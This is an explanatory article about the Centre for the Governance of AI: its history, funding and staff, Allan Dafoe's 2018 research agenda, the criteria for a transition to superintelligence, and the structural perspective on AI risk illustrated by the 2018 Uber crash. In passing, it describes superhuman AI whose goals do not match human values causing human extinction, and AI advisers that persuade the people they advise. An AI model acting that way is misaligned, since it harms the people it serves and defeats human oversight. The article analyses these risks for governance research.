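# The Centre for the Governance of AI on societal adaptation and the political economy of advanced AI

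## The Centre for the Governance of AI and the concepts its work uses

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organization with its main office in London. Its staff study how governments, companies and other institutions should respond to advances in artificial intelligence. They also advise those institutions and run fellowships for people who want to enter the field. Governance here includes laws, company policies, technical standards, international agreements, public programs and anything else that steers how people build and use AI. GovAI's research has focused mainly on security threats. A smaller share of its researchers' work examines how AI affects incomes, markets and the balance of power, and how societies can adjust.

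### From a Yale research group to a nonprofit

GovAI grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which followed at Oxford in 2017. According to GovAI's own history, Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded the centre under its present name in 2018. It was first based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked on the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published in May 2018 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said the new centre had almost a dozen people.

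GovAI's founding premise was that AI would probably transform the world within decades. Ben Garfinkel, now its executive director, concedes in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that this was speculative in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that could beat the best human players at Go and certain Atari games.

The centre left Oxford because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not allow a dual appointment. The centre's standing as an Oxford research centre depended on Dafoe's post, so its leaders chose to set up a nonprofit. At the time, GovAI also cited a nonprofit's much lower administrative overhead and the fact that most of the centre's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

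GovAI dates its independence to 2021, but for the next three years it relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. Its sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism at the relaunch and later Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for projects from the same philanthropic movement. Effective Ventures' trustees had formal authority over GovAI during that period, although GovAI described itself as autonomous in practice. The two separated in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

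Since then the parent organization has been American. Its legal name is the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code with a registered office in Newark, Delaware. It controls a British subsidiary, a company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits in the United Kingdom. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) gives details of both. The British staff moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025.

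### People, money and institutional views

After joining DeepMind, Dafoe served as GovAI's president and chaired its advisory board until 2024, when a formal board of directors replaced the advisory one. As of late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page lists him as an affiliate and as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. Garfinkel became acting director at the relaunch and has led the organization since. He was a founding member of the Yale group and has written on AI and security and on the causes of war.

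Markus Anderljung co-authored GovAI's main paper on societal adaptation. Anderljung was head of policy at the relaunch, was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office in 2022, and became director of policy and research in 2024. Anderljung was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By November 2026, Anderljung was a principal researcher and John Halstead was director of research.

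Two economists matter for the later sections. Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, was GovAI's Economics of AI Lead from the relaunch until at least May 2024. This was probably never an ordinary staff job, since GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) counts some academics whom GovAI did not employ among its core researchers. Korinek no longer appears on the team page. According to the Darden School of Business' *Anton Korinek* profile, Korinek is faculty director of an initiative on the economics of transformative AI at Virginia and sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. Sam Manning joined GovAI in 2023 as its first staff researcher on labor automation and remains there as a senior research fellow. According to GovAI's *Sam Manning* page, Manning had earlier done research at OpenAI and worked on a randomized trial of a guaranteed income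 in the United States.

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting positions, up from around 30 a year before. Its spending has grown faster than its headcount, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. About 60 percent of the 2025 total went to staff costs and another fifth to facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. By late November 2026 the team page listed about 60 people, not counting affiliates and board members.

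GovAI is funded by philanthropy. Its donors in 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many people who gave through online platforms. Open Philanthropy had long been the largest donor. In 2024 it was about to commit enough to cover most of GovAI's expenses for two years, and GovAI described a wider range of supporters as important for its resilience. This reliance on one donor is probably a bigger concern for the research's independence than corporate donations, since GovAI had a policy, in the years before 2024, of not accepting money from for-profit organizations.

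GovAI is linked to AI companies through its people. When it announced that it was leaving Oxford, a reader asked in the comments how an organization co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like DeepMind's owner. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decisions concerned. Dafoe, the most obvious case, has since left the board, but four of GovAI's current affiliates work at Google DeepMind, and GovAI's researchers give AI companies feedback on their safety policies. These links deserve most attention when a paper's conclusions go against the companies' interests, as with proposals to share out their profits or limit their power.

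In practice, GovAI leaves views to its authors. Its papers and submissions to US government consultations carry individual names, and its annual reports use phrases such as "GovAI researchers argued". Many authors also come from other institutions. A much-cited 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) had 24 authors from a wide range of institutions. The reply to the question about DeepMind described GovAI's policy work up to then as "(small c) conservative" and said it seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. That description fits less well now. The 2023 paper called for government intervention and considered a licensing regime, and a 2025 report on British AI policy proposed a new regulator. These are still the positions of the people who signed them, and GovAI's researchers need not agree with one another.

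### Concepts from economics and social science

Much of the research uses terms that economists and political scientists take for granted. One is *externality*, a harm or benefit to people who have no part in the decision that causes it. A delivery firm with an old diesel van pays for the fuel and the driver, but not for the asthma of the people who live along the route. If one trip earns the firm $20 and does $30 of harm to the residents' health, the firm will still make the trip, although everyone taken together ends up $10 worse off. An AI developer can be in the same position when it releases a model that criminals find useful, because it collects the revenue and bears only part of the damage. Externalities can also be good, as when one person's vaccination protects the neighbors.

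A *collective action problem* arises when each member of a group does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. At a concert, any one spectator sees better by standing up, whatever the others do. Once everyone stands, nobody sees better than before and everyone is less comfortable. Unlike the van's owner, the spectators both cause the harm and suffer it. They would all gain from a rule that kept everyone seated, but no one gains by sitting down alone. In his 2018 interview, Dafoe applied this logic to AI, citing DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening".

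Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through most of the economy and changes many activities. It lit rooms, then powered factory motors, refrigerators and telephones. Dafoe expected AI to be a general-purpose technology too, and his contrast with nuclear energy shows why this matters for governance. Nuclear energy was useful, but most of the economy could do without it. Its dangerous steps were also fairly easy to tell apart from the harmless ones, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of the atom, proposed to control exactly those dangerous steps. An AI agent built for a harmless task, however, can often do a harmful one too, and the economic reward for building it is far larger than for nuclear energy. Restricting a general-purpose technology therefore tends to mean giving up large benefits.

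*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A technology can be general-purpose without reaching that level, as the personal computer arguably shows. The definition also doesn't require a machine that outperforms people at everything. In 2018, Dafoe used a looser version, AI that could "radically disrupt wealth, power, or world order", and argued that even the AI of that year might do so with only more data, sensors and computing power. Possible results included mass unemployment, world markets controlled by a few firms, and surveillance good enough to reveal the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. At the start of 2026, Garfinkel wrote that the open question was no longer whether AI would transform the world but what decision-makers could do about it.

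How soon any of this reaches people depends on *diffusion*, the process by which an AI capability becomes available to more users and developers. The US military built satellite navigation for its own forces, for example, and decades later it was in nearly every phone. Economists often use "diffusion" to mean adoption, the point at which firms and households put a technology to work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist on GovAI's board, has compared adoption across countries to see how technological revolutions help some powers rise while others decline. Adoption can come years after availability. A hospital may have access to a capable model long before it changes how its wards run, while a fraudster with the same access has much less to reorganize and may start using it sooner.

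The *labor share* is the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose a bakery has $200,000 left each year after paying for flour and power, and pays $120,000 of that in wages. Labor's share is 60 percent. The owner then buys an automatic oven, and the bakery's income rises to $300,000 while its wage bill rises to $150,000. Labor's share has dropped to 50 percent, even though the bakers together earn a quarter more than before. The labor share can therefore fall without pay falling, and much of the argument about AI and wages is over whether pay will fall too.

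Social scientists also distinguish *agency*, people's capacity to choose and act, from *structure*, the rules, incentives and relationships within which they choose. If a crossroads has a crash every month, an investigator can take each crash separately and ask whether the driver was drunk, tired or on the phone. A traffic engineer looks at the hedge that blocks the view, and perhaps at a local courier firm that pays its drivers by the delivery. Both can be right about the same crash, but the engineer's answer is more useful if new drivers keep having the same accident. Structure does not fully determine what people do, and people can change it. Residents who complain for long enough may get the hedge cut down. Social scientists have long disagreed about how much weight agency and structure each deserve.

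### Which of GovAI's research follows

The sections below cover GovAI's research on the world around AI developers. They begin with the research agenda that Dafoe published in 2018 and the structural perspective on risk that followed. They then cover models of racing and of attack and defense, the economics of growth and jobs, proposals for sharing AI profits, the concentration of power, and societal adaptation, which GovAI planned to expand in 2026 under the name AI resilience. Most of GovAI's work concerns what developers and their regulators should do: safety policies, audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, control over computing power, and technical systems for managing AI agents. The sections discuss that work only where it affects how much adjusting is left to the rest of society.

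## What the 2018 research agenda asked about politics, wealth and transition

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) is 53 pages long and consists mainly of questions, with short arguments and references attached. He drafted it in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. He warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose", and did not rank the questions because he thought researchers should choose according to their own skills and interests. There were far more questions than people to answer them; GovAI counted five full-time researchers in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

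Dafoe limited the agenda to extreme risks, without claiming that they were likely or that they mattered more than ordinary ones. He wrote for scholars, officials and donors who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He also thought that risks needed earlier attention than opportunities and that markets were less likely to deal with them. Because of this focus, he treated unemployment and inequality, which are harms in their own right, mainly as possible causes of something larger, such as the end of democratic government.

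Dafoe sorts the questions into three clusters and compares them to the problems of building a new city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe, much as a builder needs to know the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers the competing aims of firms, governments, researchers and publics, who correspond to the city's developers, residents and businesses. *Ideal governance* covers the institutions these groups would build if they could cooperate well enough, which correspond to the city's master plan. He calls ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his document and in the field.

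### Four sources of catastrophic risk

*Robust totalitarianism* is rule by an elite or a single leader whom citizens can no longer remove. Lie detection, social manipulation, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons could let a government find its opponents early and suppress them. Dafoe thought this could happen in democracies too.

AI could also lead to war between great powers. It might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power so quickly that a state would rather fight now than later from a weaker position. War could also start by mistake if AI made a crisis escalate faster than leaders could follow.

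Another danger is that superhuman AI whose goals do not match human values could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe expected the risk to be much greater if companies or countries were racing, because safety measures probably take time and money that a developer in a close race would rather save.

The last source is *value erosion from competition*. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what keeps it competitive. Actors that stick to their values lose wealth and power to those that compromise, whose habits come to dominate even if nobody likes the result. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a country that protects AI workers whose welfare matters morally from exploitation. It would have higher costs than a country that didn't, and in a fiercely competitive world economy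 it would fall behind.

The argument depends on how steep the trade-off is between competitiveness and other values. When competitive pressure is low enough, a country can spend part of its income on things that do not make it stronger, as rich countries do with museums and pensions. Dafoe assumes a steep trade-off without saying what would make it steep, so his agenda gives little basis for judging how likely value erosion is.

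Dafoe describes all four risks as negative externalities, because the harm falls partly on people who did not cause it. He adds that they are unusually hard to manage, since the harm may be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. He therefore concludes that good institutions are close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. The label fits a company that builds a dangerous system well, but value erosion is closer to a collective action problem, like the one at the concert. With totalitarianism, the firm that sells the surveillance system creates the externality. But the ruler who buys it wants control over other people, so someone would have to limit the ruler's power as well as improve developers' incentives.

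Dafoe saw that the usual approach to AI safety, which looks for faults in a particular system, missed part of this. He used the term "AI systemic risks" for harms that emerge when many agents compete and cooperate. For example, AI could make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if no system malfunctioned and no one misused it. He and Remco Zwetsloot developed this idea into the structural perspective in a 2019 essay.

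### Surveillance, repression and the form of government

Domestic politics and the international economy take up about seven pages of the agenda. Dafoe lists six things that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic. One is how unequally people control wealth, and the other five are technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

His argument about surveillance starts from the data people already produce through searches, emails, phone locations and their faces on camera. AI could turn this data into a fairly complete picture of what someone does, intends and feels, and of whom they know. Power would then shift to whoever can use that picture, which in most countries means the state, and authoritarian states would gain the most. Autonomous weapons would also remove one of the few checks on dictators, which is that officers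 and soldiers can refuse to crush a protest.

Dafoe did not think surveillance was always bad, because states might need it to verify an agreement on AI or to stop someone from building a weapon that could destroy the world. He pointed to cryptographic methods that let a computer search encrypted data for evidence of a crime without revealing the rest to anyone. A government that wants to watch its opponents has no reason to adopt these methods, so they would protect privacy mainly where law and courts still bind the state.

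AI advisers and software for collective action are the two technologies that could strengthen citizens. An adviser could make it easier for people to follow politics. Coordination software could let an American voter promise to back a third-party candidate only if 40 percent of the other voters agreed to do the same. Dafoe expected capable advisers to come late, perhaps close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains. In that case rulers would have had their new tools first. His guess now looks wrong, since Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report for 2025 that ordinary people spend large parts of their days chatting with AI systems. This does not necessarily give citizens more power, however, because a system that can advise people can also persuade them.

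Dafoe thought these domestic questions mattered less if AGI arrived within ten years. He gave no reason, though he may have assumed that forms of government change too slowly. Elsewhere he said that extremely capable surveillance AI could be much easier to build than AGI. If so, a short timeline is a poor reason to postpone the questions.

### Jobs, inequality and redistribution

Dafoe thought AI would very likely increase inequality between people. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so the best producer can serve a whole market, and AI widens the range of products that firms can deliver digitally. AI also replaces middle-class jobs, and when he wrote, the replacement jobs tended to pay less. Labor's share of income was already falling, and he expected it to keep falling as AI approached human ability. Capital ownership is far more unequal than wages, so a larger share for capital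 means more inequality.

Dafoe noted that AI might displace enough workers to cause a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression, even without any single striking new capability. He quoted Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who suspected that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by the middle of the century. Summers was extrapolating from existing trends, which did not yet include any driving jobs lost to self-driving vehicles.

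Dafoe also suggested that AI was producing natural monopolies, markets that tend to end up with a single firm. His examples were Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online retail. He thought the growth of such firms plausibly explained part of the fall in the labor share. The examples are weak evidence about AI, because all three were already very strong in their markets before modern machine learning took off around 2012. Dafoe allowed that AI might only be associated with their rise.

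He expected voters to demand that such firms share their gains, but the studies he cites suggest voters could react in different ways. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found in surveys from 17 European countries that people in jobs that were easier to automate favored redistribution more. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that in 15 European democracies, people more exposed to automation gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. Both results are correlations, and both could hold for the same voters. A government elected on such votes might restrict trade or immigration and leave profits alone.

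Public opinion can also move faster than governments want. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, US intelligence was well aware of Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to play the event down. But within months the public reaction had changed American technology policy and led to a new military research agency, ARPA. Dafoe wanted researchers to study groups that had already gone through an employment shock or a new form of surveillance, so they could anticipate how larger populations would react.

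### How countries would divide the gains

The monopoly argument also applies internationally. A firm with better AI attracts more customers, and their data improves the AI, which attracts still more customers. AI services are also expensive to develop and cheap to provide, and talent gathers in a few places such as Silicon Valley. If these tendencies last, a few firms in a few countries could take most of the profit from AI.

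Countries without such firms would then have reason to build their own. Dafoe calls it *AI nationalism* or *AI mercantilism* when governments spend heavily to support national champions and shut out foreign rivals. He saw early signs of this in the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google and in China's exclusion of Google and Facebook. He also asked whether a country like Canada, which was investing in AI research, could keep the returns or would only train people for American companies.

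Job losses would hit some countries harder than others. A government that taxed profitable AI companies to pay for retraining and benefits might drive them abroad, and other governments might cut their own taxes to attract them. Dafoe asked whether states could agree on a global tax system to prevent this race to the bottom. He noted that they might not need one if AI companies' assets and markets were tied to particular places. More recent evidence is mixed. AI depends on data centers, which can't be moved once they are built. But in a 2025 comparison for GovAI, Amelia Michael estimated that building and running a 100-megawatt data center costs about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. The estimate is provisional, but if it is roughly right, a tax break could decide where companies build the next one.

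Dafoe expected economic questions like these to dominate only until AI gave states a military advantage. After that, he thought, security would come first.

### Criteria for a transition to superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a colleague in the Oxford program, looked further ahead in a paper they first wrote in 2016 and published in a book in 2020. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence will arrive this century. By superintelligence they mean general AI that greatly outstrips human thinking and can replace almost all human labor. They then ask which qualities of policy would become more important.

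People disagree about what policy should aim for, so Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid taking sides. Suppose someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today. Under the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence, the same person should give it a weight of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*, where *c* is the same for everyone. A socialist and a libertarian would still disagree, but both would shift their weights in the same direction by the same amount. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that attaches an arrow to every point. The approach works only if the arrows form a pattern, and they argue that this is true for twelve criteria.

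| Group | Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually arrives, and people get useful products soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers have affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and conditions encourage caution |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can avert a catastrophe, someone is able to take them in time |
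| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly while they adapt |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Goals that few people oppose, and that would cost a tiny share of resources, get that share |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated or reshuffled |
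| Population | Mind crime prevention | People do not mistreat digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new beings to avoid mass poverty and distorted elections |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers can think afresh and follow the technology |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Institutions can act quickly, or can slow AI down |
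| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances |

The criteria on allocation bear most directly on wealth. The authors argue for universal benefit on grounds of fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the danger, so she should also share in the gains. From this they draw a general principle that people should be compensated for risks others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm. They add that a clumsy version could discourage useful experiments by charging innovators for the risks they create when they rarely collect all the benefits.

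Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The idea is that a small share of a huge economy can pay for a great deal. A basic income of $40,000 a year for 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5 percent of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on the measure. This takes about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years, but superintelligence might greatly shorten this. In such a world, the authors argue, whether the rich give 1 percent or 10 percent matters less than whether they give anything at all.

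Low cost does not guarantee that anyone will pay, particularly if governments are competing to keep taxes low. The solution in both documents is to make commitments early, while nobody knows who will own the most valuable AI. Most people value their first million dollars more than their tenth, so at that stage they should be willing to give up part of a possible fortune in return for a guaranteed share if someone else wins. These commitments would be hard to enforce, because whoever wins will have a strong reason to break the promise and may have the power to do so. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that a drastic reshuffling of wealth might come with large-scale violations of contracts, and they favor continuity partly because such bargains need stable institutions.

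Some of the criteria also conflict with the aim of avoiding totalitarianism. Conditional stabilization might require intensive global surveillance or a single authority that no one can challenge, and a dictator could use either to make his rule permanent. Dafoe acknowledges this tension in his agenda, where he describes security and autonomy as the two crucial principles and says they conflict, but neither document resolves it.

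Digital minds would raise a further problem for democracy. If they could vote and copy themselves, any group could win an election by making enough copies. Societies would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or accept that votes go to whoever can pay for copies.

### What GovAI took up and what it left

GovAI's researchers have since worked on many of these questions. Employment has probably received the most attention, in *GPTs Are GPTs*, *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* and *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*. The Windfall Clause, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* and *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* deal with sharing the gains. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* covers public opinion, and *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* covers war. Korinek and Jai Vipra wrote on market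 concentration, and other researchers returned to the future of democracy.

Surveillance and repression have received much less attention. Garfinkel reviewed the relevant cryptography in 2018, but neither GovAI's list of 2025 publications nor the analysis posts on its website from 2021 to November 2026 include a title about how governments might use AI to control their own citizens. Neither list has a title on tax competition, value erosion or the welfare of digital minds. GovAI planned to start work in 2026 on how states use AI, including for military purposes. By November 2026, its homepage featured research on autonomous drones and a survey of 185 officials about how they use AI at work.

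## The structural perspective on AI risk

Six months after Dafoe's agenda came out, he and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, developed its remarks on systemic risks into a general way of thinking about risk. They published their essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

### Looking past the last step

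Most discussion of AI risk at the time divided it into accidents and misuse. *Accident risk* is the risk of harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. *Misuse risk* comes from people using AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, such as by faking a video of a politician. Engineers can reduce accidents by making systems more robust and easier to inspect. Governments and researchers can reduce misuse by reviewing research before publication, restricting access and punishing offenders.

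Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that both headings draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The chain is often much longer, and a government could step in earlier. A technology can also do harm while working as intended, with nobody misusing it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail on interlocking schedules, and the trains ran as intended. According to a prominent account, these plans forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, so leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves took steps that helped start and widen the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. If Germany's leaders wanted a war to expand their power, as the historian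 Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s, their aims explain more than the timetables do. The example therefore illustrates a structural cause better than it shows that such causes are common.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have had to change to prevent a harm. Someone worried about misuse would change a malicious person's motives or access. Someone worried about accidents would want a more careful or more skilled engineer. Either way, changing one agent makes the harm much less likely. The *structural perspective* assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

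An example with invented numbers shows when the test works. Suppose 20 hikers cross a slope and each has a 10 percent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is about 88 percent, and it is still about 86 percent if one hiker stays home. If the slope were gentler and each hiker's chance were 1 percent, the chance of an avalanche would be only about 18 percent. But with just two hikers on the steep slope, the chance is 19 percent, and keeping one home cuts it to 10 percent. Structure therefore matters most when many people could set off the harm. In a confrontation between two nuclear powers, one leader's behavior can still make a large difference.

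### How AI could change the pressures on people

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike forces*, the weapons a country could still use after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missiles serve this purpose because they are hard to find. AI could help a rival combine data from many sensors, track these weapons and perhaps destroy them. A government that feared losing them would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI.

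Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. The fear alone could be enough, since governments act on what they believe about their rivals. But a threatened government can build decoys or hide its submarines better, and AI may help it do so.

Computer networks raise a similar problem. Breaking into a rival's network takes preparation, so a government has a reason to do it before any conflict starts, even if it only wants to watch for planned attacks. A rival that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether it is meant for defense or attack. Scholars call this the *cybersecurity dilemma*. Many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would increase the pressure to break in early and escalate quickly.

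The essay's economic examples, monopoly and job loss, also appear in Dafoe's agenda and involve no hostility. If an insurer kept all its claims staff out of loyalty when AI could do their work, it could lose customers to cheaper rivals, and many of the jobs would disappear anyway. This case passes the one-agent test more clearly than the nuclear case, because thousands of employers decide separately. The same competition may lower the price of insurance, so structural effects can be good for some people and bad for others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention structural benefits only briefly, as something for researchers to explore.

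### How incentives shape AI: the Uber crash

In turn, competition, careers and laws affect the safety of AI systems. The essay's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected her early enough to prevent the crash and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

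The official findings support much of this, but they give the technical fault more weight than the essay does. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary investigation that the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car had to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact, and the disabled brake could not respond. The software had failed to identify her correctly for almost five seconds, so better software might also have saved her.

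In November 2019, nine months after the essay, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have, as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

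The one-agent test gives a mixed result. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but Uber would still have been running test cars with the emergency brake off and weak supervision, so a similar crash could have followed. Uber is also a single agent, and if its managers had put safety first, the risk would have fallen sharply without any change in the market. Whether the cause counts as structural therefore depends on whether the agent is the operator, the company or the industry. Showing that competition rather than bad management was the problem would require comparing Uber with rivals in the same market, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't do.

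Safety researchers have since looked more closely at the company itself. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three technological disasters to argue that AI developers can drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process they have. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on past disasters, and recommends designing hazards out of a system to reduce the need to control them. Disasters are a biased sample, however, because studying them can't show how many organizations had the same habits and avoided disaster.

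### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives that lead a company to switch off a brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. No authority has that power between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". American leaders might then accept a risk of accidents even if they fully understood it.

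The essay ends with two recommendations. The first is to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy. People worried about misuse were already learning from biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were learning from machine learning engineers, but few had studied how segregation or war can happen without anyone necessarily wanting it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly blame social scientists, who, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

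The second is to spend more time on shared norms and institutions, because one company or country often cannot reduce a structural risk alone. Countries would have to agree on the problem and on where to draw the lines. They would also need the technical means to detect violations and the political will to punish them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted this work to start while international relations were fairly calm. Their precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Such agreements can lapse, as the missile treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2002.

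### A category of risk or a way of looking at it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a perspective but also write of "structural risks", and many readers took these to be a third kind of risk. For example, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites their essay for the third.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), by GovAI researcher Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is first of all a perspective, which people can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. A better question is how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Someone could still define a category of risks in which structural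 causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

They do find two groupings useful, one for each half of the essay. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash or the spread of a dangerous model because researchers build their reputations by publishing. The second is risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groupings overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, a propagandist who floods the internet with machine-written lies is misusing AI, but AI has also made the lies cheap enough to be worth producing.

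In a later comment, Clarke doubted that even these categories helped. Things often go wrong through a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and incentives, so sorting risks by which cause is "mostly" responsible adds confusion, because it's unclear what "mostly" means. A reader suggested using the law's scale of fault instead, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This scale suits the disabled brake better than the word "accident" does. It is less useful for the railways, because it grades the fault of individuals, and a war can start without anyone being much at fault.

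David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticized the older pair of terms more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. "Misuse" is misleading because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger argues that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal gain.

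Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with obvious risks that nobody had reduced, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular was at fault. Krueger accepted the point, but worried that people would then think developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives not to be. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some version of the distinction, because newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about a villain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives Krueger's critics some support by defining accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems, which leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

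Krueger later explained that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. That objection seems right, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe make it too. But Krueger and Shah also disagree about whether a structural risk can be somebody's fault. Krueger sees negligent developers as a central part of the problem, while Shah takes the word "structural" to suggest that there is no culprit.

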